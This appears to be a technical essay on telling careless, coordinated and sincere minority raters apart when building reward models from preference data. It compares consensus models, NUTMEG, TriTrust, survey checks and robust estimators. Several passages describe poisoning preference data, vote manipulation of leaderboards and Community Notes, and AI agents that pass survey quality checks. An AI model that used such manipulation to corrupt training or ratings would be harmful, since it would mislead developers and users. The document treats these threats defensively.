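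Romney and colleagues write that the method covers shared beliefs, not idiosyncratic preferences, and that "preference" data need other models. Their field data from a Guatemalan town show why. When people sorted 27 diseases by whether they were contagious, the first factor accounted for 69% of the variance and the second for 8%. When they sorted the same diseases by whether the remedy should be hot or cold, the first two factors accounted for 23% and 20%, and eleven people had negative loadings. Romney and colleagues concluded that the informants had no coherent shared beliefs about hot and cold remedies.

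Mueller and Veinott (2008), in *Cultural Mixture Modeling*, objected that a failed test can mean either that everyone is different or that there are several groups, each with its own answer key. They proposed a mixture model instead. The analyst picks a number of groups and assigns people to them at random. A program works out each group's typical answers, moves each person to the group whose answers fit them best, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The analyst tries several numbers of groups and keeps the number that fits best after a penalty for each extra group.

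In the hot–cold data, this method found two groups that agreed about 13 of the diseases and disagreed about the other 14. For those 14, one group tended to assign hot remedies to contagious diseases and cold remedies to the rest, and the other did the reverse. The correlations between contagion and hot remedies were 0.79 and −0.85, but they count as one finding because two groups that disagree on every disease in a list must have roughly opposite correlations. The evidence is modest, with only about two dozen informants. Still, answers that had looked disordered had much the same structure as the hypothetical pool, with half of the items contested.

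Mueller and Veinott also ran both methods on 19 votes in the US Senate. The first eigenvalue was 25 times the second, yet more than half of the senators had negative loadings. This happens when nearly every item is contested, because two opposed camps then form a single pattern in which one camp's votes are the reverse of the other's. A developer who looked only at the ratio would mistake this for strong consensus. The mixture model, which had no information about party, found four groups that followed party lines almost perfectly.

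The sign of a loading is therefore as important as its size, but some versions of the method discard it. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) used consensus theory to compare language models with respondents to the World Values Survey. They warn that high competence means closeness to the majority pattern, not better cultural knowledge. But their competence formula takes the absolute value of the loading, so in a pool where every item was contested, their method would rate the opposing camp as highly competent and average its answers with the majority's.

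A ratio below 3 doesn't prove that there are several groups either. Four of the eight datasets in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) had ratios between 2.62 and 2.81, and a consensus model still performed well on them. *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)* (Lacy and Snodgrass, 2016) replaces the ratio with a measure of how much better the inferred key and competences predict people's answers than guessing does. This measure is easier to interpret, but a single figure for the whole pool can still hide a minority. In the hypothetical pool, the majority's key alone predicts 86% of all votes.

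A better check is to subtract the agreement that the main pattern predicts and look at what remains. *What makes partnerships work?* does this for a survey of beliefs about successful partnerships, using each pair's competences to predict their agreement. It finds a correlation of 0.752 between the observed and leftover agreement, which suggests that subgroups may exist beneath the overall consensus. In the hypothetical pool with 20% contested items, two minority raters should agree at 0.63² ≈ 0.39 if they merely know less than the others, but they agree at 0.81. Careless raters would have little agreement left over.

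Romney and colleagues describe a study in which people identified manioc plants in a garden. Those who agreed most with the group also agreed most with themselves when asked again, as should happen when there is a single answer key. A minority rater in the hypothetical pool agrees with their own earlier answers about 90% of the time but with the majority's answer 50% of the time, and a careless rater is unlikely to show that combination.

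### Fitting groups and reliability together

The mixture model sorts people into groups and scores how well each person fits each group, but it doesn't give each person an error rate of their own. MACE, which Hovy and colleagues introduced in 2013, does the opposite. It is a widely used statistical model of raters, and it estimates each one's reliability on the assumption that every item has a single true label. NUTMEG, by Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, keeps MACE's account of reliability and allows a different true label for each group of raters. It describes how the votes could have come about in four steps:

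1. Each item has one true label for every group. Before seeing the votes, the model treats all labels as equally likely.
2. Each time a rater j judges an item, there is a probability θ of a real answer and 1 − θ of "spam". Every rater has their own θ, which serves as their competence.
3. A rater who gives a real answer always gives their group's true label.
4. A rater who spams picks a label according to a personal habit, such as usually choosing "offensive". This may produce the right label by luck.

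MACE is the same model with only one group. The fitting procedure finds the labels, competences and habits that best explain the votes. By default, it starts by assuming that most raters are either very reliable or very unreliable.

In the hypothetical pool, a majority rater has a competence of 0.9, since 0.9 plus half of the remaining 0.1 gives 95% agreement. Under MACE, a minority rater agrees with the inferred true labels only 50% of the time, so their competence is 0. Given each rater's group, NUTMEG assigns the minority rater 0.9 as well. Filtering by competence would therefore remove the minority rater under MACE but keep them under NUTMEG, based on the same votes.

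Ivey and colleagues tested this with simulated data. They created 150 raters, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, and gave each one a spamming rate. Each of the 500 items had two possible labels and got five votes. They varied the share of items on which the groups differed from 0 to 100%, and the average spamming rate from 0 to 25%. Averaged over all runs, the correlation between estimated and true rater competence was 0.81 for NUTMEG and 0.58 for MACE. As the groups differed on more items, MACE and four other standard methods recovered fewer of the minority's labels. NUTMEG recovered most of them and did about as well as the other methods on the majority's labels.

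This setup favors NUTMEG. The simulated raters behave as the model assumes, so a careful rater always agrees with their group, and the program is given everyone's correct group. The averages also include runs in which the groups disagree about everything, which is rare in practice. When the groups disagreed about very little, NUTMEG overestimated the disagreement, so a developer might mistake rating errors for a minority view.

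With five votes per item, about a third of the items will also get no vote from a minority of 30 by chance, and another 40% or so will get just one. For an item with no minority vote, NUTMEG averages what it inferred for the minority on other items where the observed groups have the same labels. If the minority usually sides with the majority, the model assigns it the majority's answer, even though none of its members rated that item. Ivey and colleagues switched this step off when they trained classifiers on real data.

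In a further simulation with 10% spam and 20% contested items, NUTMEG recovered 92% of the minority's labels from five votes per item when the minority was 30% of the pool. With a 10% minority, it would need more than 15 votes per item to do as well. Ivey and colleagues advise developers to make sure every group covers enough items rather than simply collecting more votes.

### Declared groups and discovered groups

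NUTMEG requires each rater's group as an input, which is a strong assumption. Ivey and colleagues used demographic categories in their test on real data. Suppose that the hypothetical pool has 50 men and 50 women, and that the twenty minority raters are ten men and ten women. If a developer groups raters by sex, each group has 40 majority raters and 10 minority raters. NUTMEG then infers the majority's label for both groups and gives all twenty dissenters a competence of about 0, as MACE does. The result still looks pluralistic because it contains separate labels for men and women.

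Declared groups can also create new outliers. If 12 of the 20 people in a declared group share the minority's view, the other eight become dissenters within the group and lose their competence score, even though they agree with most of the pool.

The test on real data gave mixed results. Ivey and colleagues trained classifiers to predict how people of different genders, ages, races and education levels would rate text, then compared the predictions with ratings from people who had not contributed to the training data. For politeness, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted these ratings more closely than those trained on majority votes, MACE's labels or the raw votes. For offensiveness, the method made no significant difference. Ivey and colleagues suggest that people's views of offensive text didn't vary systematically with these traits. Raters may still have differed in ways these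 traits didn't capture.

Behavioral clustering avoids this by grouping people according to how they vote, as Mueller and Veinott's mixture model does. It needs no personal data and can find a rater type that cuts across every demographic category. *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses* (Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder, 2014) adds a similar search for several cultures to consensus theory, for answers on a continuous scale. Ivey and colleagues note that NUTMEG could take its groups from such a clustering, but they did not test this.

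*Toward Deployable Pluralistic Alignment in Robotics* goes further and trains one reward model for each group of users with similar preferences. Its method, PREC, first learns to represent a robot's movements without using any preference labels, so mistaken labels can't distort this step. It then pools the feedback of similar users, which reduces the effect of noise in each user's few labels. In simulated locomotion tasks, total user welfare was higher with this method than with one policy for everybody or a separate policy for each person.

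Clustering groups raters because they agree, so their agreement afterwards is weak evidence of a shared preference. Twenty raters who click at random form 190 pairs, and if each pair shares ten comparisons, about two pairs will match on nine or more by luck. Forming the groups on one half of the comparisons and measuring agreement on the other half avoids this problem. In the second half, the lucky pairs will agree only about 50% of the time, while real minority raters will still agree about 90% of the time.

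A developer can also model each rater individually instead of grouping them. Jinadu and Ding (2023), in *Noise Correction on Subjective Datasets*, trained a network with a separate output for every rater, then divided each rater's labels by their loss into sets called "agree" and "disagree". They had noticed that high-loss labels on subjective data tend to be minority opinions. In a hate-speech dataset, however, 55.4% of the low-loss labels and 48.9% of the high-loss labels matched the majority, so the division does little to identify who dissented. They also didn't ask the raters again, which could have shown whether the high-loss labels were mistakes.

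### Trust weights that can turn negative

A newer family of methods learns how far to trust each rater while it trains the reward model. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, introduce one called TriTrust. It gives rater k a trust weight α and models their choice as

P(rater k prefers A to B) = σ(α(r(A) − r(B)))

This is the extended Bradley–Terry model again, with α as the rater's reliability. During training, α rises for a rater whose votes usually agree with the shared scores and stays near zero for one whose votes are unrelated to them. α becomes negative for a rater who usually votes against the scores, and the model then reverses their votes.

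This works well on the problem Hosseini and colleagues tested. They simulated four raters who compared clips of robots. Three were reliable, and one always chose the worse clip. No two raters saw the same pair of clips. The method learned positive weights for the reliable raters and a negative weight for the fourth. On a task where a robot sweeps an object into a target area, it performed almost as well as a system trained on the true reward, while a standard method that weighted the raters equally failed to learn the task.

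Hosseini and colleagues do not consider diverse preferences because, they write, the objective in robotics is usually standardized, unlike in language models, where some users want short answers and others want detail. That justification does not apply when a developer uses the method for language models.

The next table applies the formula to a minority rater in the hypothetical pool. This original calculation holds the scores at the values that fit the majority and gives majority raters a weight of 1.

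| Share of comparisons that are contested | Minority rater gives the majority's answer | Trust weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 1 |
| 20% | 77% | 0.41 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 23% | −0.41 |
| 100% | 5% | −1 |

Letting the minority's votes influence the scores changes the sizes of the intermediate weights but not their signs. With half of the items contested, TriTrust gives no weight to a principled minority, as if its members were clicking at random. With more than half contested, it trains on the opposite of their choices. At 80%, it also reverses their votes on the uncontested 20% of items, where they were right 95% of the time. The same rater's votes can be counted, ignored or reversed, depending on which comparisons the developer included.

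Hosseini and colleagues also multiply each rater's loss by the size of that rater's trust weight, to keep the reward model from fitting noise. The weight therefore reduces the rater's pull on the scores twice, so a moderately distrusted rater with a weight of 0.41 has their pull multiplied by about 0.17.

The votes alone also don't determine which side is trustworthy. Hosseini and colleagues prove that reversing all the scores and weights together leaves every predicted choice unchanged. In practice, training starts by giving every rater a small positive weight, so the larger camp usually determines the direction of the scores. They state that the method needs a reliable majority, and in a test with five raters, performance stayed low when adversarial raters dominated. With a different rater pool, the method could learn to reverse the votes of people who are now in the majority.

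They list the single weight per rater as a limitation and suggest letting trust vary with context. For a minority rater, such a model might learn a weight of 1 on uncontested items and −1 on contested ones. Those weights would work very well for detecting a second group, but using them in training would reverse the votes that express the minority's view. A developer can use learned weights to decide which raters to look at more closely. A rater whose weight is near or below zero but who gives good answers on uncontested items isn't clicking at random or inverting their answers.

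### When the pattern is too faint

Most preference datasets have little overlap between raters. In Ivey and colleagues' simulation, where each rater judges about 17 of the 500 items, two raters share fewer than half an item on average, which is too little to tell whether they agree. If the developer already knows who the 30 minority raters are, their 435 pairs provide about 195 shared judgments, enough to distinguish 90.5% agreement from 50%. Otherwise, the developer has to search for the group in a mostly empty matrix of ratings.

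The cheapest way to make raters comparable is to give them all the same block of comparisons, mixed in with the rest. If the block contains 20 uncontested items and 20 on which raters disagreed in a pilot study, every pair of raters shares 40 comparisons, and the developer can check each rater on both types. TriTrust can link raters who share no comparisons because it trains one reward model on all their judgments, but that model assumes a common standard that a minority might reject.

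Small groups are hard to detect even when all raters judge the same comparisons. If only three of the hundred raters shared the minority view, their eigenvalue would be about 2.6, not far above the value of about 2 expected by chance if twenty others clicked at random. A group with three members in the rater pool might have thousands among the model's users. The developer can recruit more raters who are likely to share the view and repeat the analysis.

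A view that only one rater holds can't produce mutual agreement. Romney and colleagues exclude such views by design, since they see no coherent culture in which each person has their own answers. The developer can check this rater only on uncontested items and repeated questions. If the rater does well on both, there is no evidence of noise, and the fact that no one else in a pool of a hundred shares the view isn't a reason to remove the votes. But one person's votes are too few to train a separate reward model on, and they don't show how many other people would answer the same way.

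## Use outside evidence to identify careless and coordinated raters

Agreement among dissenters rules out independent guessing, but a campaign produces agreement too. Suppose the twenty campaigners in world 3 study a real community and vote on every comparison as its members would, including the occasional slip or change of mind. Their votes then have the same distribution as those of the twenty sincere members in world 2. A loss, an agreement matrix, a retest score, a trust weight or any other calculation that uses only votes therefore can't distinguish the two worlds, even with more votes. The developer needs evidence from outside the votes.

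### What a campaign gives up by imitating a minority

To imitate this closely, the campaigners have to answer uncontested items carefully, which gives the developer useful data. They also have to follow the community on every contested item, even where its view doesn't serve them, and they can promote only views that real people hold. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) makes the general point that untrusted data resembling the good data can bias the result only a little, while data that would bias it more looks different enough for an algorithm to separate.

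Campaigners can still inflate a real minority. Suppose 80 raters prefer A, five sincerely prefer B, and fifteen campaigners imitate those five. A's fitted share is 80%, but it would be 94% without the campaigners. The campaign has quadrupled the votes for B, and comparing the campaigners with the sincere raters won't reveal it.

Campaigners who care about one topic give up even less, because they can vote like ordinary raters on everything else. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct an example for one existing method of learning from diverse raters. A single rater exaggerates a preference about a feature that doesn't matter to anybody, and gains enough influence to make the trained model arbitrarily bad. This is a theoretical worst case, but it suggests developers should watch questions on which most raters have no strong view.

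### How real the threat is

*SAFER* (2025), a paper on what reward models learn, reviews experiments in which corrupting less than 1% of the preference data was enough to manipulate the resulting model. Some of these attacks chose the most influential labels to corrupt. Raters who receive comparisons at random can't do that, so a coordinated group of them would probably need to corrupt a larger share.

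Developers may not notice the damage from bad labels. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) found that swapping 10% of the labels at random lowered a reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences by only 0.9 percentage points. When more labels were swapped, the models' scores for the outputs they selected still rose, even when those outputs were no better than random picks.

Public rating systems are a closer parallel to a rater pool. On Community Notes, users of the social network X rate notes that add context to posts. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulated coordinated raters who marked down helpful notes only from a targeted group. When about 20% of raters did this, the system published none of the targeted notes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated that a few hundred to a few thousand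 votes could move a leading model by one place on Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by users' votes.

Reported misconduct among paid raters is mostly motivated by money. Futurism, citing internal documents obtained by *Inc.*, reports that contractors flooded a Scale AI program for training Google's models with "spam" for 11 months, including gibberish and AI-generated reasoning. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to AI training accounts. These people want to be paid and have no reason to favor B, so most of them belong with the careless raters. But someone who wants to influence a model could also buy an account.

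Five kinds of outside evidence can help to tell careless, coordinated and sincere raters apart.

| Evidence | Cost | What it can catch | Whom it may wrongly exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment by random invitation | High | Campaigns that rely on volunteers | People who ignore invitations, and groups too small to appear in the sample |
| Account and timing records | Low | Duplicate accounts, scripted voting | Fast readers, people who share a connection, honest workers in barred countries |
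| Attention checks and uncontested items | Low | Random clicking, inverted answers | Young and less educated raters, especially if the check requires a lot of reading |
| Written reasons | Moderate | Copied answers, misread questions | People who write little or in a second language |
| Answers from verified people | High per person, but few are needed | Groups whose votes differ from those of the people they claim to represent | Any group that the verified set leaves out |

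### Recruitment

Campaigners can't volunteer for a panel that invites people at random. If 2,000 of a million adults are campaigners, a random sample of 100 has about an 18% chance of including any of them, while an open sign-up page could admit them all.

Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* compared recruitment methods among 62,639 people. It counted respondents as bogus if they lived outside the country, gave several irrelevant answers, took the survey more than once, or approved of everything. Bogus respondents made up 7% of a crowdsourced poll, 5% of polls that anyone could join, and 1% of panels recruited by postal address.

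Small percentages like these can make a rare view look like a sizable minority view. In an online poll that people could choose to join, 20% of American adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* reports that 3% agreed when a randomly recruited panel was asked the same question. A developer who saw only the first figure would see an 80–20 split and might try to preserve a view that few of the people in the poll held.

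A random sample also lets the developer correct a group's share of the votes without deciding who is lying. Suppose B gets 20% of the votes in an open pool but 5 of 100 votes in a random sample. If true support were 20%, a random sample of 100 would almost never contain so few votes for B. The surplus in the open pool might come from a campaign, or from sincere supporters who were more eager to sign up. In both cases the developer can weight the votes for B down to about 5% of the total.

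Random invitation is expensive and still misses people. *Investigating Respondent Attention to Experimental Text Lengths* (Rettig and Blom, 2024) used a German panel with a cumulative response rate of 12%, counting from the original recruitment. A group that makes up 1% of the population will supply about one person in a sample of 100, so the developer has to recruit more members of small groups separately.

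### Account and timing records

Most platforms already keep records of logins, devices, payments and working times, so these records cost little to use. They can also make a coordinated attack more expensive. In the leaderboard study, the cost of an attack is the number of accounts times the price of each, plus the cost of the votes and a one-off preparation cost. Identity checks raise the price of an account, and a limit on votes per account increases the number of accounts an attacker needs. According to the study, a well-funded attacker could still avoid detection by hiring many real people.

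It also proposes a statistical test, which assumes that honest users have similar preferences and flags voters whose choices deviate from the usual pattern. Because this is a form of outlier removal, it would flag voters with sincere minority preferences and miss hired voters who make plausible choices.

A single type of record, such as an internet address, can hide duplicate raters or make separate people look like duplicates. Pew Research Center found 172 respondents who were probably duplicates because their written answers matched, but they had used 150 different internet addresses. A family or a college may share one address. If twenty new accounts from the same church hall all vote for B, they might be part of a campaign, or they might belong to parishioners whom the developer's own recruiter visited. The records show that the accounts are connected, but not whether the votes are sincere.

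Location is also a poor guide to honesty. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts, which exists because platforms pay much less for the same kind of work in poorer countries. Business Insider reports that Scale AI barred users from some countries to curb cheating. These bans remove honest workers along with the cheats and leave fewer people from those cultures in the pool. They also encourage people there to buy accounts, so votes labeled "European" may come from somewhere else. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a case in which supposed bots turned out to be people abroad with limited English filling in surveys for money. Limited English would also be typical of honest recent immigrants.

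Working speed alone is no better. In Pew Research Center's study, 87% of bogus respondents did not rush, and those in the crowdsourced poll took a median of 701 seconds, against 489 for everyone else. Rettig and Blom tested a common cut-off of 300 milliseconds per word against a direct check of whether people had read the text. The cut-off wrongly flagged about 17% of the respondents who had passed the check. Highly educated people made up 43.8% of this group and 33.2% of the sample, probably because they read faster.

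### Attention checks and who fails them

An attention check is a question that anyone who reads it can answer, such as an instruction to choose "Silver". In Pew Research Center's study, 84% of bogus respondents passed the attention check, and 76% passed both it and the speed check. In the crowdsourced poll, where bogus answers were most common, the two checks together caught only 7% of bogus respondents.

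AI agents can also pass quality checks. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an automated respondent that passed 99.8% of them in 6,000 trials. This does not show how many respondents are agents. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that Westwood overstates the case, and Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data* reports their finding that AI has contaminated little survey data so far. One of these critics works for Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants, and another used to advise it. Agents are improving quickly, so a low rate in past surveys is weak evidence that the next rating project will have few of them.

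Asking raters directly whether they are using AI takes a few seconds and is worth doing. In experiments with three browser-using agents, *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found that the agents often identified themselves as AI and refused to answer surveys meant for people. It recommends giving explicit instructions about AI use, asking about it, and recording keystrokes. An attacker can tell an agent to lie, so asking mainly catches people who are taking a shortcut.

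Attention checks also remove some groups more than others. Rettig and Blom hid an instruction in a survey question that asked readers to click on a logo instead of answering, and 60.8% of 4,026 people did so. Women, older people and the better educated passed more often. The make-up of the sample before and after the check implies that about 52% of people with low education passed, compared with 66% of people with high education. If the twenty raters for B all had low education and the eighty for A all had high education, a filter with these pass rates would shrink the minority from 20% of the pool to about 16.5%, even though it doesn't use their preferences.

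Other studies partly agree. *Paying Attention to Inattentive Survey Respondents* also found more inattention among the young and less educated. *Analyze the Attentive and Bypass Bias* found consistent differences only by age and race, both modest, and none by politics. But Li (2022) compared survey answers with official voting records and found that people who failed attention checks answered less accurately. Li concludes that how to treat them depends on a trade-off between bias and variance, because dropping them may distort the sample and keeping them adds error.

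The length of the text affects pass rates more than any of these traits. In Rettig and Blom's study, the pass rate was 79.4% when the instruction stood alone and 41.1% when it came at the end of four paragraphs. Developers should therefore keep checks short and build them from uncontested comparisons, which test whether a rater can do the job, rather than from trick instructions, which test whether the rater reads instructions they may not need.

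### Asking raters for their reasons

Asking the twenty why they chose B may not help, because people can give convincing reasons for choices they never made. Wu had 50 people compare pairs of AI responses and explain each choice. On four of the comparisons, the page that asked for an explanation secretly showed the rejected response as the chosen one. People missed 91% of these swaps, and the explanations they then wrote were as long as those for their real choices and took as much time to write. One participant praised a response as "specific and accurate" although it contained factual errors and the participant had just rejected it.

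The responses were short texts on unfamiliar subjects. In earlier experiments on moral attitudes that Wu cites, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps at the time, so raters' explanations may be better evidence where they hold strong views. Even there, a confused explanation isn't evidence of dishonesty, and a fluent one is little evidence of sincerity because campaigners can prepare it.

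Raters may also have a chatbot write their reasons. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers had noticed AI-written ones, mostly from the writing style, and more than half of the 44 excluded such answers. Excluding them could discard sincere votes from a rater who uses AI to write in a second language. Detection software doesn't solve this problem. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found that existing detectors did little better than chance when AI agents imitated a whole person. A method that combined several traces of the agents' behavior across the survey did better, although targeted prompting could remove any one of them.

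Raters' written reasons are most useful for finding copied answers and misunderstood questions. Pew Research Center found duplicates by comparing six written answers per person and then reading the similar pairs, ignoring matches on common phrases such as "not sure". Similar reasons among the twenty need the same caution, because members of one faith may all cite the same teaching. If a rater writes that B "follows the style guide better" when the question was about respect, the question needs rewording.

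### What a few trusted answers can do

The developer can also collect a small set of answers from people whose identity and sincerity somebody has checked. Charikar and colleagues call this the semi-verified model. Most of the data is untrusted, and only an unknown share α of it comes from the population of interest, but a few trusted points certainly do. When α is below one half, an algorithm without trusted points can at best return several candidate answers, which is called list-decodable learning. Choosing among m candidates then takes a number of trusted points that grows only with the logarithm of m.

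*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) applies the idea to rating. A manager wants to find the best items in a large set, but most of the workers rating them may be unreliable or may collude. If dishonest workers copy the honest workers' pattern of ratings but shuffle which items receive them, both groups' ratings look equally coherent, and the manager can tell which group is honest only by comparing them with the manager's own ratings.

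The method uses the agreement among reliable workers, who form a cluster containing at least a share α of the pool. At most 1/α separate clusters can be that large. The manager rates a few random items, checks which cluster matches those ratings, and uses that cluster's judgments for the rest. The ratings are too sparse to compare workers directly, so the algorithm fills in the missing ones by assuming that there are only a few distinct rating patterns.

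To find the best share β of the items, with an average quality at most ε below the true best, and to succeed with 99% probability, the theorem requires (up to constant factors):

- ratings per worker: 1/(βα³ε⁴)
- ratings by the manager: ln(1/(αβε))/(βε²)

If there are as many workers as items, the number of ratings needed from each worker and from the manager doesn't depend on the number of items. With β = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and 80% reliable workers, the formulas give about 39,000 ratings per worker and 640 by the manager. With 20% reliable workers, they give 2.5 million and 920. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the number of ratings required per worker is probably higher than necessary. The manager's work increases by less than half, even though most of the workers in the second case are unreliable.

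The theorem also assumes that workers receive random items, that reliable workers make independent errors, and that reliable workers' rankings roughly match the manager's. A worker therefore counts as reliable because they agree with the manager. If the manager prefers A, the method selects the eighty and discards the twenty, whether the twenty are campaigners or a sincere minority.

*Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) uses trusted answers to remove dishonest workers. If at least 20% of workers are honest and almost never wrong, dishonest workers alone can't make up much more than 80% of a vote. A larger majority must therefore include honest workers, so the algorithm accepts its answer. When the majority is smaller, the algorithm can ask a trusted expert and drop the workers who got the answer wrong. Colluding workers therefore have to answer correctly or risk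 being dropped. This method works for questions that have a right answer. If it were used on preferences, it would treat minority raters as wrong on every contested comparison and drop them.

### Whose judgment the trusted set encodes

A trusted set drawn from the developer's staff shows which raters agree with the staff. That is the right check when raters apply a style guide, and a pharmacist's answers can be used the same way to check medical facts. For questions about preferences, the trusted set has to include verified members of each group whose view might be legitimate. Otherwise, ratings from a group missing from the set will look like bad data.

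Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, turn the method round to recover a minority's preferences from a mixed dataset. In their example, a company has product ratings from many customers and wants to know what students like, but it didn't record who was a student. It hires a few students to rate a random selection of products. An algorithm combines these ratings with the old data to infer what students think of nearly all the products, even if the other customers' ratings are hostile. This is possible if the students' share of the data exceeds

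1/(2 − 2p)^r

where r is the number of products that each customer rated and p is the chance that a student's rating is an error. With no errors and ten ratings each, a share above 1/1,024 is enough. For raters who make mistakes 5% of the time, as in the hypothetical pool, a minority of 20% needs at least three votes per rater, since the threshold falls from 27.7% at two votes to 14.6% at three.

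Below the threshold, the remaining raters can arrange their votes so that the dataset contains no information about the group. Above it, the proof requires more raters than the number of items raised to the power r, where r is the number of votes per rater. With 1,000 comparisons and three votes each, that is over a billion raters. Developers can't run this procedure as it stands, but they can use the principle that a few verified members of a group reveal which pattern in a mixed pool belongs to that group.

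Verified members can also help to expose a campaign. Suppose members of the community behind B recommend the care home when a parent needs constant nursing, and would choose A on 80% of such comparisons. The developer adds ten of these comparisons to the task without telling the raters. A sincere member has a 99.4% chance of choosing A at least five times, while a campaigner who votes for B 95% of the time has a chance of less than 0.01%. Campaigners who know the community well could still pass, but only by voting against their own campaign on these comparisons.

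This test can be unfair if the verified members are too alike. If they all come from one organization, real members who don't share that organization's official view may look like impostors. The developer should recruit verified members through several routes and treat a failed test as a reason to investigate.

### When people misreport their group

Asking people whether they belong to a group can be a very unreliable way to find its members when the group is small. Suppose 1% of 10,000 respondents belong and 3% of respondents answer at random. The 300 random respondents give about 150 yeses and the 9,700 attentive ones give 97, so only 39% of the yeses come from attentive members. If the 300 always answer yes, as some bogus respondents do, that share drops to 24%. If the group made up 20% of the population, 93% of the yeses would come from attentive members, even with the same 3% answering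 at random.

False members can also hide a group's view. If real members prefer B 95% of the time and random respondents choose it half the time, the 247 people will appear to prefer B only 68% of the time. The developer might conclude that the group is divided when its members nearly all agree.

*The Perils of Cherry Picking Low Frequency Events in Large Sample Surveys*, by Ansolabehere, Luks and Schaffner, re-examines a 2014 study that used a large American survey to estimate how many non-citizens vote. If 0.1% of 19,500 citizens tick the wrong box, about 19 citizens will be counted alongside 500 real non-citizens, and most of the 19 will be voters. Some respondents answered the citizenship question in both 2010 and 2012. Official records showed that three of the 20 who switched from citizen to non-citizen had voted in 2010, while none of the 85 who said both times that they were non-citizens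 had. Ansolabehere and colleagues conclude that the true rate was probably zero. Their sample is too small to show that, since a rate of up to about 3.5% is consistent with finding no voters among 85 people, but it shows how a tiny error rate can account for the original finding.

Asking a question twice removes some careless answers. Of the 150 people in the example who said yes at random, about 75 would say yes again, so genuine members would rise from 39% to 56% of the group. But someone who deliberately claims a false identity will probably repeat it. In a survey described in Education Week (2014), 458 teenagers said that they were adopted. Follow-up interviews with the teenagers or their parents showed that 88 of them, or 19%, had lied. Those 88 had also exaggerated their drinking, truancy and other problems, so the researchers at first overestimated the risks that adopted children face.

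Researchers call such people mischievous responders. The Illinois News Bureau reports an analysis by Robinson-Cimpian in which 80% of the teenagers with the most extreme patterns of answers said they were lesbian, gay, bisexual or questioning, compared with 1% of those with moderate patterns. Dropping everyone with an extreme pattern would remove many jokers, but also any honest teenager with several uncommon traits. For a trusted set, which needs only a few dozen people, it is safer to confirm each person's group membership by interview or through someone who knows them than to rely on a box they ticked.

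## Choose an estimator that can keep more than one answer

Suppose the twenty raters who chose B have passed every check so far. They repeat their answers, agree with one another, do well on uncontested items and show no sign of coordination. The developer still has to choose an estimator for the 80–20 vote, and that choice determines how much of the twenty raters' view the result keeps. As before, the calculations on this vote are original and apply published formulas.

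### Two opposite kinds of robustness

Trimming drops the votes that fit worst, while distributionally robust optimization (DRO) gives them more weight. Statisticians call both methods robust, partly by historical accident. According to the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), Peter Huber coined the term "distributional robustness" in 1981 for methods that cope with outliers.

Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, distinguish the two methods by when the problem arises. Robust statistics deals with errors that entered the data before the analyst fitted a model, so the analyst looks for a more favorable version of the data, with the errors removed. DRO deals with differences between the sample and the population the model is later used on, so the analyst prepares for an unfavorable version. A reward model faces both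 problems, because some raters clicked carelessly and the model's users may include far more people like the twenty than the rater pool did.

The two methods are mirror images in the notation of Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Survival Models Under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*. Each vote's weight can fall to zero or rise to a fixed multiple of its ordinary weight:

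- Trimming a share ε allows a multiple of 1/(1 − ε) and chooses the weights that make the average loss as small as possible.
- DRO with a setting α allows a multiple of 1/α and chooses the weights that make the average loss as large as possible.

In both cases the developer looks for the scores that do best under the resulting weights.

Trimming 20% of the 80–20 vote gives 100–0, as before, because the eighty votes for A get a weight of 1.25 each, which uses up the total weight of 100. DRO with α = 0.4 allows weights up to 2.5. Each of the twenty votes for B gets that weight, 50 in all, and the votes for A share the other 50, so the fit is 50–50. The ordinary fit gives every vote a weight of 1 and stays at 80–20.

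DRO with α = 0.4 minimizes the average loss of the worst-fitted 40% of votes. Statisticians call this average the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). A higher α moves the fit back towards the ordinary one, giving A 60% at α = 0.5 and 75% at α = 0.8. Below 0.4 the fit stays at 50–50, because if the model favored B, the votes for A would become the worst-fitted ones and move the fit back.

The method protects groups without knowing who belongs to them. If a group casts at least a share α of the votes, its average loss can't exceed the average loss of the worst-fitted share α, so reducing that average limits the group's loss. The developer therefore sets α to the size of the smallest group they promise to protect, whereas ε in trimming is the size of the largest group they are prepared to lose.

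But DRO protects anyone the model fits badly, whatever the reason. In world 1, where every rater favours A by four to one, it still returns 50–50, which matches no rater's preference. In world 3, it raises the campaigners' share of the influence from a fifth to half. Even five careless votes for B against 95 for A produce a 50–50 fit if the developer sets α to 0.1.

A 50–50 fit doesn't keep two answers either. It sets the score gap between A and B to zero, so training leaves the model's odds between them unchanged. The twenty raters have stopped the model from learning the majority's preference, but it hasn't learned theirs either.

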